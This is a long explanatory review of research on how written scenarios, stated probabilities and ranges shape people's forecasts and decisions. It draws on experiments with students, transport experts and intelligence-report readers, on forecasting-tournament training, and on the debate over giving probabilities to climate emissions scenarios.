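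On average, students who wrote a worst case expected to miss the deadline if it came true, but their actual predictions were no later than those of the other groups. They rated their worst cases at 4.2 out of 10 for plausibility, compared with 7.4 for the best cases and 8.6 for the realistic accounts. Across all three groups, students expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline but finished almost exactly on it. No student predicted finishing late, although 20% did.

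Writing a scenario yourself is therefore not enough to make it influential. In later experiments, pessimistic scenarios had no effect when students also wrote optimistic ones, or even when the pessimistic ones were plausible. But people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted someone else's finishing time. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people have a motive to disregard bad news about their own plans. A company forecasting sales of its own product may share this motive, which a reader with no stake in a story may lack.

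Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal found that people can also disregard a scenario because it clashes with recent data. They gave 68 business students graphs of 20 weeks of demand for six mobile phones and tablets. For each product, students forecast the next week's demand, estimated the chance that actual demand would be within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to produce. Their factory could make 750 units in total. One group saw only the graphs. Two other groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. For example, one phone's optimistic scenario described good reviews, and its pessimistic scenario described a dispute with a key supplier.

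The experimenters had generated the graphs by adding random variation to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. The table shows how far the students' forecasts were from 125 on average and the results of their production decisions.

| Group | Average error of forecasts | Average chance of having enough stock | Expected total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 units | 44.9% | 665 units |
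| Mildly worded pair | 24.3 units | 42.2% | 628 units |
| Strongly worded pair | 23.4 units | 42.6% | 643 units |

Students given scenarios made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions than students without them. When the experimenters replaced the students' forecasts with a commercial program's and adjusted the decisions to match, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The poorer forecasts therefore seem to explain the poorer decisions.

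The forecasts were poorer because students read too much into the latest week. In the graphs with less random variation, each unit of demand above the average in the latest week raised their forecasts by about 1.1 units without scenarios and 1.5 units with them, when it should not have raised them at all. The experimenters suggest that students focused on whichever scenario agreed with the latest movement and discounted the other. For example, if demand had just gone up, the good reviews would seem to explain why, and the supplier dispute would seem less relevant.

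Pairs of scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. The experimenters used each student's answers to calculate how much variation in demand the student expected. For example, a student might forecast 140 units and give an 80% chance that demand would be within 5% of that, or between 133 and 147. The middle 80% of a bell curve spans 2.56 standard deviations, so the implied standard deviation is 14 / 2.56, or about 5.5 units. The implied standard deviation averaged about 5 or 6 units in all three groups, but the true figure was 12.5 for half of the products and 25 for the others. Only six of the 408 answers implied too much variation. Even so, the students who had read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

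The scenarios in this experiment could not have improved the forecasts, because demand was random. A forecaster who considered news of a real supplier dispute might do better than one who saw only a graph. The experiment also had no group that read a single scenario, so the harm may come from reading any scenario at all.

### The effect of an opposite scenario

In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019), people forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or a worst-case scenario would come true. Some had read only that scenario, while others had also read the opposite one.

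People were forecasting what would happen in the world described by one scenario, so the second scenario should have made no difference. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, explains two ways it might have influenced them anyway. A pessimistic story would pull an optimistic forecast down under assimilation, or push it further up under contrast.

According to *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020), people in the experiments made higher best-case forecasts and lower worst-case forecasts when they had seen both scenarios than when they had seen only one. They were also more confident in their forecasts for a given scenario when they had seen both.

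Contrast between scenarios can make a forecaster seem more cautious. Suppose people who read only one scenario forecast sales of 140 units in the best case or 110 in the worst case, and people who read both forecast 150 and 100. A planner who uses the two forecasts as the ends of a range will get a range of 50 units from the people who read both, instead of 30, even though those people are more confident in each forecast. The experiments asked what would follow if a scenario came true, so they do not show that a second scenario makes people think either one is more likely.

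*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a randomized test of climate messages, provides some evidence on perceived likelihood. The letters presented one future in which society acts on climate change and another in which it does not. Compared with a control group, readers felt more positive about the future with action and more negative about the one without it, but they also thought the future with action was less likely. This conflicts with the general finding that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. It suggests that a frightening alternative could make a hopeful future harder to believe in. The analysis covered 1,654 people, but it was exploratory and not preregistered, so it needs repeating.

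### Transport experts and real investments

Most of these participants were students or members of the public who would not be affected by their forecasts. Phadnis and colleagues studied experts, including company owners, transport executives and government planners, at workshops run for US transport agencies. The experts judged proposed investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years, and knew the agencies would consider their views.

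Before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were in that advice. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of organizations in each group. Experts read their scenario, discussed it with others who had the same one, and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. They answered the original questions again. In the afternoon, they watched videos of all the scenarios, compared the groups' votes and answered a third time.

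At a workshop for an ocean port, experts changed their advice or their confidence in it for 69.5% of the 285 judgments between the first and last answers. Average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 0.5 is an even chance and 1 is certainty. At a workshop for a state transport department, 55% of judgments changed, but the experts were "highly certain" of 46% of their judgments both before and after. Some experts became more confident and others less, so the changes canceled out.

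The agency wanted advice on what to build whatever the future held, but after reading a single scenario, the experts tended to change their opinions of an investment to match how it fared in that scenario. Among the changed judgments at the port, 63% became more favorable when a group had voted the investment useful, compared with 47% overall. When a group had voted it wasteful, 69% became less favorable, compared with 53% overall.

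Experts who began with complete certainty changed their judgments less often. At the port, 37% of their judgments changed after one scenario, compared with 71% of all judgments. They may have dismissed scenarios that did not fit their views, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did. But an expert who is already certain that an investment is a good idea can't become more favorable to it, which would also reduce the number of changes.

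The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert to take part. People often change some of their answers when they repeat a questionnaire, so the number of changes is weak evidence that the scenarios had an effect. The stable average is also hard to interpret. If repeating the questionnaire tends to make people more confident, the scenarios could have lowered confidence by a similar amount without changing the average. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence, because the experts were assigned scenarios at random. But they had spent the morning discussing and voting on the investments, which may have influenced them as much as the scenario did.

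### Better choices without better probabilities

Seeing several scenarios may improve people's decisions even if it doesn't improve their confidence or forecasts. At a third workshop, for a federal agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts to choose among investment strategies that differed in flexibility. Before seeing the scenarios, the experts chose the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, 65% of the time. Afterwards they chose it 50% of the time, and chose one of the more flexible strategies 23% of the time, up from 12%. This workshop had no control group either.

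An experiment on managing a fishery did have a comparison group. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy that would meet several goals despite great uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool to explore the options, but some received scenarios and others forecasts. The Center for Climate Systems Research's project description of the same name describes the forecasts as best-estimate probabilities. Both groups explored the options similarly, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which perform well across the full range of possible futures. This was largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

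That extra attention is useful when a bad outcome would be disastrous and a safe strategy costs little. If the safe strategy is expensive, people may spend too much to avoid something very unlikely. A preference for robust strategies therefore doesn't show that people have judged the probabilities well. They may even prefer these strategies because they give the worst case more weight than its probability justifies, much as Schoemaker suggested that one bias could counteract another.

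Scenario planning may help with biases besides overconfidence. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, such as lives saved instead of lives lost. Scenario planning also had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools did, although Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated this quality themselves.

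### Stories with two endings

Some scenarios, including *AI 2027*, follow one story to a branch point and then give two endings. Kuhn and Sniezek's results suggest that readers of both endings may be just as confident as readers of one. If contrast also occurs between endings, a good ending could seem better, and a bad one worse, than it would alone. Readers might still plan more cautiously, as people did in the fishery experiment.

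A story with two endings has only one version of its early steps, while separate scenarios can differ from the first event, which at least reminds readers that the early steps are uncertain. Suppose the opening has a 10% chance of happening and the two endings are equally likely after it. Each complete story then has a 5% chance. A reader who compares only the endings might give each a 50% chance, which is correct if the opening happens but ten times too high for the whole story. Neither ending covers the 90% chance that the opening never happens.

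None of these experiments tested a story that splits partway through. Most measured confidence in a forecast or recommendation rather than the probability of the scenario itself, and Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's scenarios were only a paragraph long. A direct test would randomly assign people to read a long story with one ending, the other ending or both, or to read nothing, as a control. Everyone would then estimate the probability of the opening, of each complete story, and of each outcome regardless of how it came about.

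Splitting the scenario into two endings would counter the conjunction fallacy if readers of one ending made the error and readers of both did not. Readers' estimates for the shared opening would also matter, because a second ending might make the author seem more careful. Readers could then trust the opening more and give both complete stories too high a probability.

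## Experiments that attach a probability or a range to a story

An author can state how likely a scenario is. If the figure were well judged and readers adopted it as their own, they would not mistake a plausible story for a probable one. In experiments with fictional intelligence reports, readers considered the stated probability, but many still based their judgments partly on the story.

### Intelligence reports with a stated chance

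Intelligence agencies tend to describe threats in prose and rarely put a number on them. *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) examines how people use forecasts that contain both a story and a number. Dieckmann's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (2007), describes this research in more detail and with more conditions.

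The reports were about a page long and warned of possible terrorist attacks, such as a bomb in a government building in Washington or on a passenger ship in New York. In a preliminary test, 17 psychology graduate students read four of these reports, which at this stage gave no probability, and named the lowest and highest chance of an attack they thought reasonable. The ranges varied widely, with some students giving about 20% to 70% and others going no higher than 0.01%.

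For the first main experiment, Dieckmann recruited 305 people from the Eugene, Oregon, area. Each read one forecast of the Washington attack. About half saw only a short summary, and the others also read a narrative account of the evidence. The forecast gave the chance of an attack as either 5% or 20%, or in roughly equivalent words, "highly unlikely" or "fairly unlikely". The table shows their average ratings of the risk on a scale from 0 to 10.

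| What people read | Chance of 5% | Chance of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 4.08 | 5.04 |
| Summary and narrative evidence | 4.99 | 5.28 |

People judged a 5% forecast with a narrative to be about as risky as a 20% forecast without one. People who read the narrative also found the report more useful and the analyst more knowledgeable and trustworthy.

These readers may not have been mistaken. The analyst's figure should already reflect the evidence, so a reader who trusts it completely has no reason to raise it after reading the details. But some readers may think the analyst has underestimated the danger. The question was also about risk, which depends on an attack's severity as well as its likelihood, and a vivid account can make the same attack seem more severe.

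Ratings also varied with how the forecast expressed the probability. Among people who read the narrative, the average rating rose from 4.2 to 5.4 when the forecast gave 20% instead of 5%. It hardly changed when the forecast gave 20 out of 100 instead of 5 out of 100, even though using frequencies had often reduced conjunction errors. When the forecast used words, the attack described as more likely received the lower average rating. Each of these averages came from only about 20 people, so the differences between formats are uncertain.

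*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a larger experiment, in which 1,202 people recruited online read a fictional intelligence assessment. Their understanding of its probabilities matched NATO's intended meanings better when it gave numerical ranges, with or without words, than when it gave only words. An author who calls a scenario "unlikely" may therefore communicate little about its probability.

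### How far readers follow the number

In the next experiment, Dieckmann asked 87 participants directly about likelihood. All had a degree, and most were graduate or law students. Each read four reports with narrative evidence. One report gave no probability, and the others put the chance of an attack at 1%, 5% and 10%. Dieckmann matched the numbers to the reports at random. The participants were split into three groups of 29. The first saw each number as a plain probability, the second saw it as how sure the analysts were, and the third saw it with a range around it. In *Numeracy and risk perception*, Peters gives a sample of 58 for one of the studies in the 2009 paper, so that paper seems to have used two of the three groups.

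The table shows readers' estimates of the chance of an attack. A few very high answers raised the ordinary averages, so the last column uses a type of average that gives extreme answers little weight.

| Chance stated in the report | Ordinary average | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 25% |
| 1% | 22% | 5% |
| 5% | 24% | 7% |
| 10% | 26% | 15% |

The stated number clearly affected readers' estimates. The typical estimate was 25% for a story without a number and only 5% for one with a stated chance of 1%. But the mean estimate for the 1% forecasts was still 22%, because some readers gave estimates far above the stated figure. Only 39% of readers ranked the three attacks with stated chances consistently with those chances, and 68% thought the 10% attack was more likely than the 1% attack. The reports described different attacks, so a reader could reasonably have found the evidence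 for the 1% attack more convincing. The reports with numbers also included an estimate of deaths and damage, unlike the report without a number, although there is no obvious reason this would have lowered readers' estimates.

In this experiment, the stated chances always lowered readers' estimates, because every one was well below what readers would have guessed from the story. If readers would give a story a 25% chance and its author gives it 60%, the annotation could instead make them more overconfident, so its value depends on how good the author's judgment is.

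People rated the reports that included a number slightly more useful for making decisions, at about 4.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.3 for the report without one. They found the sources equally credible with and without numbers, whereas in the earlier experiment the narrative had made the analyst seem more trustworthy.

### Numerate readers and the story

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use basic probability and mathematics. Dieckmann and colleagues (2009) found that more numerate readers made more use of the stated chance, while less numerate readers relied more on the narrative evidence. In the dissertation's version of the experiment, readers in the lower part of the numeracy range gave nearly the same estimates whatever number the report gave. Their estimates depended more on how credible and coherent they found the evidence.

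These less numerate readers were still university graduates. The group averaged 12.3 out of 15 on the numeracy test, compared with 9.7 in the Oregon sample. Published scenarios may reach many readers who would make even less use of a number.

Across all 87 readers, the credibility and coherence of the evidence had about twice as large an effect on estimates as the stated chance did. Credibility and coherence are close to what other psychologists call plausibility, so readers still judged by plausibility even when they were given a number. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Dieckmann assigned the numbers at random, while readers rated the evidence themselves after estimating the chance of an attack. Readers who had already decided that an attack was likely may have rated the evidence more highly for that reason.

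### Personal accounts and statistics

A similar problem arises in medicine when patients read both statistics and other people's stories. In *The narrative bias revisited*, Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015) told students in Germany about a vaccine for an invented disease. The students saw a statistic, with a diagram, showing that the vaccine caused adverse events in either 5% or 40% of people. They then read 20 short accounts from an imaginary internet forum, of which either one or eight described an adverse event. The accounts therefore also implied a rate of 5% or 40%, which did not always match the statistic.

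The table shows how strongly each kind of information influenced the answers of 277 students. The effects are on a common scale, where 0 means no influence.

| What the students judged | Effect of the statistic | Effect of the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an adverse event, as a percentage | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Probability of an adverse event, from "almost zero" to "almost certain" | 0.56 | 0.16 |
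| How risky the vaccination is | 0.29 | 0.43 |

When students were asked for a percentage, they relied mainly on the statistic. When they were asked how risky the vaccination was, the stories influenced them more than the statistic did. Their answers about risk were the best predictor of whether they intended to get vaccinated. A reader might therefore accept an author's estimate that a story has a 10% chance of happening and still make decisions as if it were much more likely. Researchers who asked only for percentages would miss this effect.

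In a second experiment, Betsch and colleagues tested whether students paid attention to the stories only because the experimenters had supplied them, which implied that they were relevant. They found no evidence that this explained the whole effect. Changing the number of stories while keeping the share of bad outcomes the same also made no difference. People seem to have treated the stories as a sample and estimated a rate from it. If readers treat a scenario the same way, they are estimating a rate from a single case in which the outcome happens.

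The students stayed much closer to the statistic than Dieckmann's readers did to the analysts' figures. This may be because a vaccine's rate of adverse events comes from counting cases, while the chance of a particular terrorist attack is a judgment. A scenario's probability is also a judgment, so its readers may feel just as free to depart from it.

### Ranges that seem too uncertain

Authors can also state their uncertainty as a range, for example of dates or temperatures. A wide range is more likely to contain the true value than a narrower range inside it, as with the inflation forecasts of 3% to 12% and 6% to 9%.

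Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely*, showed people climate forecasts from two imaginary teams of scientists. One team might forecast warming of 1.1°C to 6.4°C and the other 2.2°C to 5.4°C. In five experiments with 923 participants, most people said that the narrow range conveyed more certainty, which is reasonable because a forecaster who knows more can often be more precise. Only about 40% chose the wide range when asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct. The others chose a narrower range or said that the two were equal, an option available in most of the experiments.

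Widening a range until it has a 90% chance of containing the truth improves calibration, but readers may conclude that the author knows less, so an author who wants to seem well informed has a reason to give a range that is too narrow. Løhre and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people sometimes preferred a narrow range that missed the correct answer to a wide one that contained it.

Readers also have to guess how likely each value within a range is. Suppose an author gives an 80% chance that an event will happen in the ten years from 2030 through 2039. If every year is equally likely, each has an 8% chance. If the author has a bell curve in mind, the chance is about 10% a year in the middle of the range and about 5% a year at the ends. *At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people differ substantially in which of these patterns they imagine. In *Inferring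 uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate people made more accurate estimates overall but were more inclined to assume that all the values were about equally likely.

A range around a probability may weaken the number's effect on readers. Among Dieckmann's 87 readers, those who saw a best estimate of 1% with a range around it typically put the chance of an attack at 22%. The groups that saw no range typically put it at about 6% and 3%. Readers may have had trouble using three numbers, or may have taken the range as a sign that the analysts did not really know. The groups were small, and the difference in how closely they followed the stated chances fell just short of statistical significance.

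Ranges had a clearer benefit for the forecaster's reputation. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) report that people looking back on a forecast tended to blame its source less, and find it more credible, when it had given a range instead of a single number. In another of Dieckmann's experiments, 81 people learned that a terrorist attack had happened and then read a report from three weeks earlier. They blamed the analysts more when the report had given a lower chance, with average ratings of 5.0 out of 10 for a 1% forecast and 4.4 for a 10% forecast. Many people seem to have treated a low probability as a wrong prediction, though a single event cannot show that a 1% forecast was poorly calibrated. Leaving out the number did not protect the analysts, who received an average blame rating of 4.7 for reports without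 one.

The same may be true of news. The University of Cambridge's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* (2020) summarizes experiments, including one on the BBC News website, in which numerical ranges helped people understand how uncertain a statistic was without reducing their trust in it. However, trusting a source is different from judging a story's probability accurately, and a range could make readers trust a scenario's author more without much reducing how probable they think the scenario is.

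### Disclaimers

None of these experiments tested a disclaimer such as "this is not a prediction", so the evidence on whether one helps is indirect. Ross, Lepper and colleagues found that explaining an event makes it seem more likely, even to people who know that it is hypothetical. The effect could be weaker for people who only read a scenario, because reading is less demanding than explaining, but knowing that a story is hypothetical does not seem to be enough to prevent it.

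A disclaimer could also warn readers that detailed stories tend to seem more likely than they are. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) review research on correcting biases and conclude that telling people about them is the cheapest method and probably the least effective. Methods that describe how an error arises and give people a way to check for it have worked better. For a scenario, this might mean asking readers to estimate the probability of the ending, however it comes about, and compare that with their estimate for the whole story.

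The wording of a disclaimer also affects what readers can learn from it. "This is not a prediction" leaves the story's probability open, so readers still have to judge it. "Many of these details will be wrong" implies that the complete story is very unlikely, but gives no indication of how likely the ending is. A reader could accept this warning and still be far too confident in the ending.

### Training forecasters

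The author's number is useful only if it is accurate, and the evidence on how to improve forecasters' numbers is stronger than the evidence on how to get readers to use them. The stronger evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

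The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes, let p be the probability that the forecaster gives to the event, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is

(p − o)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − o))² = 2(p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 every time.

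Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.42. Exaggerating to 90% worsens it to 0.50, the same as answering 50%, which claims no knowledge either way. A storyteller who treats a fairly likely step as nearly certain would be penalized in the same way if the story were scored as a forecast.

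*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment from the tournament's first year, September 2011 to April 2012. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of training or to no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, take more possibilities seriously and draw decision trees, which are diagrams of how one event could lead to others. It also warned them against overpredicting change, writing incoherent scenarios and letting the probabilities of competing outcomes total more than 100%. Tetlock, who helped lead the project, had observed this last error in the exercises on Canada.

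Probability training taught people to start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and ask how often the event had happened in those cases. It also taught them to average estimates from different sources, such as polls, models and expert panels, and to extend past trends. It warned them about overconfidence and looking only for evidence that supported what they already believed.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the use of reference classes with the 2002 US intelligence reports that Iraq very probably had weapons of mass destruction. By their count, about 13% of all countries and about 17% of Middle Eastern countries had such weapons at the time. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts had good reason to go higher than 17%. Starting from that figure would still have made them ask whether their evidence justified near certainty. Chang and colleagues found no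 record that the analysts had considered that figure.

The table shows the average Brier scores of people who worked alone in the first year, grouped by when they made their forecasts. It covers questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower scores are better.

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
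| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both courses improved accuracy across all the forecasters, including those who worked in teams, and probability training improved it more. Thinking through scenarios therefore need not make forecasts worse, although it apparently did in Tetlock's earlier exercises. But the scenario course also taught people to check their probabilities, so the improvement may not have come from imagining more futures. The researchers kept only the probability course for the second year, and it improved accuracy again.

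Chang and colleagues followed the training through all four years of the tournaments. A module that took less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.40 to 0.36, which on questions with two outcomes is like always giving the correct outcome a 58% chance instead of 55%. The gain was modest, but large for so little teaching, and it lasted for months. The module combined many principles, and the researchers could not say which of them had helped most.

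### The writer's number and the reader's belief

These gains may not carry over fully to people who write scenarios. Tournament questions stayed open for about three months on average, and forecasters saw their scores and could update their answers whenever news arrived. Someone who writes a story about the next ten years usually commits to it once and may wait years to learn how it compares with events. Scenario writers may still benefit from the same habits, such as starting from a reference class before inventing the details. Having to write down a number could itself help, since students in the health survey made fewer conjunction errors after estimating one of the parts separately.

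Readers do not get this practice. A trained author might lower a scenario's probability from 30% to 10% after looking at similar cases, but a reader who sees only the 10% has not seen that reasoning, and the story still makes the scenario seem more likely than that. Dieckmann's results suggest that less numerate readers would hardly notice the difference between 10% and 30%.

Showing readers the reference class might work better than showing them only the conclusion. An author could say that three of the last 40 governments in a similar position had fallen within a year, then explain why this one is more fragile. Readers could start from that 7.5% and decide how far the story justifies moving away from it. The tournaments trained forecasters rather than readers of forecasts, so they did not test this idea.

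## The dispute over giving scenarios probabilities

Many scenario planners would not assign a probability to a scenario even if readers would use it well. For example, the UK energy network company National Grid states that it assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, according to *The Scenario Culture* (2019). These planners can respond to concerns about the conjunction fallacy by pointing out that they have not overestimated a scenario's probability, because they never estimated it.

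### The planners' argument

Their first premise is that scenarios should make people consider futures they would otherwise ignore, so planners aim for stories that are plausible, whether or not they are probable. Derbyshire and colleagues explain that many planners find probability too restrictive because people derive it from past events and existing knowledge. An unprecedented disaster might get a low probability only because nobody understands it well, and a company that sees the low number may no longer consider the disaster. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC (2007), which assesses climate research for governments, likewise defined scenarios in its *Fourth Assessment Report* as "plausible descriptions, without ascribed likelihoods".

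Planners also worry that probabilities would make everyone focus on a single future. If four scenarios had probabilities of 45%, 30%, 20% and 5%, managers might plan for the first and forget the others. People tend to settle on one future even without probabilities. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, warns that people who receive a high, a middle and a low projection may treat the middle one as a confident forecast. Many scenario developers therefore provide an even number, so that there is no middle one.

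Planners conclude that the conjunction fallacy is no objection to their work, because the fallacy is a mistake about probability and people can use a story without judging how probable it is. A port's managers can ask whether it would survive the loss of its largest customer without estimating the chance of that loss. This is a good answer if users leave probability aside, but users who estimate it anyway, without being given a number, have to rely on intuition, which often favors the more detailed story.

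Planners cannot ignore likelihood entirely. *Global-Change Scenarios* points out that developing a scenario takes time and money, so planners must think it likely enough to justify the effort and expense. Readers may give an extreme scenario far too high a probability because it is vivid, or because they assume planners would not have included it unless they thought it likely.

### Four stories from two uncertain factors

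In Intuitive Logics, the standard scenario method in many fields, participants identify plausible outcomes and never assign them probabilities. Derbyshire and colleagues describe its eight stages, illustrated here with a made-up port deciding whether to build a new terminal.

1. The planners choose the issue, which is whether to build.
2. They list forces that could affect it, such as tariffs, fuel prices and carbon taxes.
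3. They group these forces into diagrams of cause and effect. Each diagram ends in one outcome, such as the volume of trade.
4. For each diagram, they choose the two most extreme outcomes they still find plausible, such as trade doubling or halving.
5. They rank the diagrams by how uncertain the outcome is and how much it matters, and keep the top two.
6. They combine the two outcomes of each into a grid with four boxes.
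7. They add notes on what the world would be like in each box.
8. They turn each set of notes into a story that explains how that world came about.

If the port's planners keep trade and carbon taxes, they will write one story for each box of this grid.

| | Trade doubles | Trade halves |
|---|---|---|
| **Very high carbon taxes** | Busy port, expensive fuel | Quiet port, expensive fuel |
| **No carbon taxes** | Busy port, cheap fuel | Quiet port, cheap fuel |

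The grid does not cover every possible future, although it appears to, because the fourth stage uses extreme outcomes. Suppose each of the four extreme outcomes has a 10% chance and the two factors are independent. Each box then has a 1% chance, and all four together have a 4% chance. In the remaining 96% of cases, at least one factor ends up between its extremes. A reader who assumes that one of the four stories must happen, and gives each a 25% chance, overestimates each story's probability by a factor of at least 25. The details added in the last two stages lower each story's probability further.

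Planners can reply that the details are only illustrations. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes this reading: economic growth of 4% stands for any high growth, and the scenario represents "a thick slice of future conditions" that resemble it more than they resemble the other scenarios. A few such slices might cover every future that matters for a decision. But readers have to know which details they can ignore, and this isn't obvious in a story that gives names and dates.

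### Emissions scenarios without probabilities

Climate researchers had this dispute in public. In 2000 the IPCC published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, with 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Six modeling teams developed them from four storylines about population, technology and the economy. The report assigned no probabilities and stated there was no "best-guess" scenario. It called the scenario groups "equally sound", but the organizers denied that this meant equally likely.

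In one scenario, emissions in 2100 were 30 billion tonnes of carbon, and in another they were 5.2 billion. Critics wanted to know how likely emissions were to fall outside that range, since the answer affects how much a government should spend on cutting them.

One of the critics, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001), argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people had to assess how likely warming was before they could combat it. Morgan (2010), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainties, Scenarios, and Thinking about the Future*, quotes Schneider's account of how he told the scenario group that policy analysts needed probabilities and would otherwise have to work out the implied ones for themselves, but "was not persuasive enough". Two months after Schneider's paper, two of the scenario authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in the same journal with *Identifying dangers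 in an uncertain climate*. They wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely. That is reasonable advice for researchers, but someone deciding how high to build a sea wall cannot give every outcome the same weight.

As Schneider had predicted, many later users assumed the probabilities they needed, *Global-Change Scenarios* reports. Some counted scenarios, and others treated every level of emissions in the range as equally likely. Counting gives arbitrary answers because they depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The IPCC divided them into four families, and the A1 family contained three of the six scenario groups. Someone who counts families gives A1 a 25% chance, while someone who counts groups gives it 50%. Tetlock's experts on Canada similarly gave different totals when the same question had more parts. Most later studies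 used only two or three of the 40 scenarios, which in effect gave the others no weight.

### Objections to numbers

*Global-Change Scenarios* examines several reasons for withholding probabilities from scenarios about society. One is that terms such as "high growth" are vague, so nobody can tell which futures a number covers. The report suggests authors could then use rougher descriptions, such as "more likely" or "less likely".

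Another objection is that a scenario can change the behavior it describes. A frightening forecast of emissions might lead governments to cut them, which would make the forecast wrong. But this could happen only if the scenario strongly influenced its users and they strongly influenced global emissions. A scenario without a probability could also have the same effect. Authors can also state a conditional probability. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) does this by estimating emissions if governments add no new climate policies.

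Some planners think users should judge the probabilities themselves. This can work when a few well-informed users help develop the scenarios and can challenge them. When thousands of people read a scenario, its authors often know more than readers do, and leaving out the probabilities withholds information that readers need. Others argue that nobody can know the probabilities of social change. Yet forecasters routinely give probabilities for population and economic growth, and an author who knows less can give a wider range. *Global-Change Scenarios* concedes that the range may then be too wide to be useful.

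Planners have a better case when users want a robust strategy. These users may only need to know which scenarios are likely enough to consider. They can then look for a plan that works in all of them, as people did in the fishery experiment. More precise probabilities would not change their choice unless the robust plan were expensive.

*Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when scenarios project one quantity, such as emissions, and weakest for complex narratives. It also finds that probabilities become more valuable as the audience grows larger and more diverse. These two conclusions conflict when a detailed story is written for the general public.

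The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making argued in *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013) that only one argument against giving the emissions scenarios probabilities is strictly correct. As far as the center knew, the scenario writers never made it. Each scenario gives exact figures for emissions over time, and the chance that emissions will follow an exact path is zero, just as there is zero chance that emissions in 2100 will be 30 billion tonnes to every decimal place. But this is a reason to give probabilities to ranges, such as 25 to 35 billion tonnes, rather than to omit probabilities altogether. The argument also applies only to quantities that vary continuously, so a story made up of separate events, such as an invasion and then a diplomatic break, can have a probability above zero.

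### A worst case in the newspapers

In 2002 a planning office in the US Department of Defense asked the consulting firm Global Business Network to explore how abrupt climate change might affect national security. The resulting scenario was written for experts but reached the public. *Global-Change Scenarios* recounts that the firm described a sudden change in Atlantic currents that cooled Europe by 6°F by 2020. In the scenario, food and water ran short, 400 million people migrated, and wars broke out on three continents. The firm acknowledged that this pushed the limits of plausibility but defended it as a sketch of a worst case. It did not suggest how likely the scenario was.

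The office understood that it was reading an extreme case. After the report came out in February 2004, a London newspaper claimed to have obtained it secretly and used it to criticize the US refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on emissions. Other papers suggested that the government had suppressed the report. The defense office had to explain that the report was a consultant's speculation and not US policy. The episode shows that a published scenario can reach many people who do not know how its authors meant them to use it. It does not show that readers overestimated the scenario's probability, or that stating a probability would have helped, because nobody measured how likely readers thought the scenario was.

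### Storylines and overconfidence

The engineer Granger Morgan and his colleague David Keith made a more serious charge in 2008, arguing that detailed scenarios without probabilities can make people's judgments worse. In Morgan's summary, adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable to most people and makes it harder for them to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome, some of which may be just as likely. People may therefore give the story too high a probability and the outcome too narrow a range. Morgan attributes this to the availability heuristic in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*.

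Morgan also found support for the charge in a 2001 chapter by Larry Gregory, an advocate of scenarios. Gregory recommended scenarios to practitioners as a way to raise people's expectations that an event would happen, which could help win acceptance for a forecast. If scenarios can do this, their writers can't assume readers will ignore probability.

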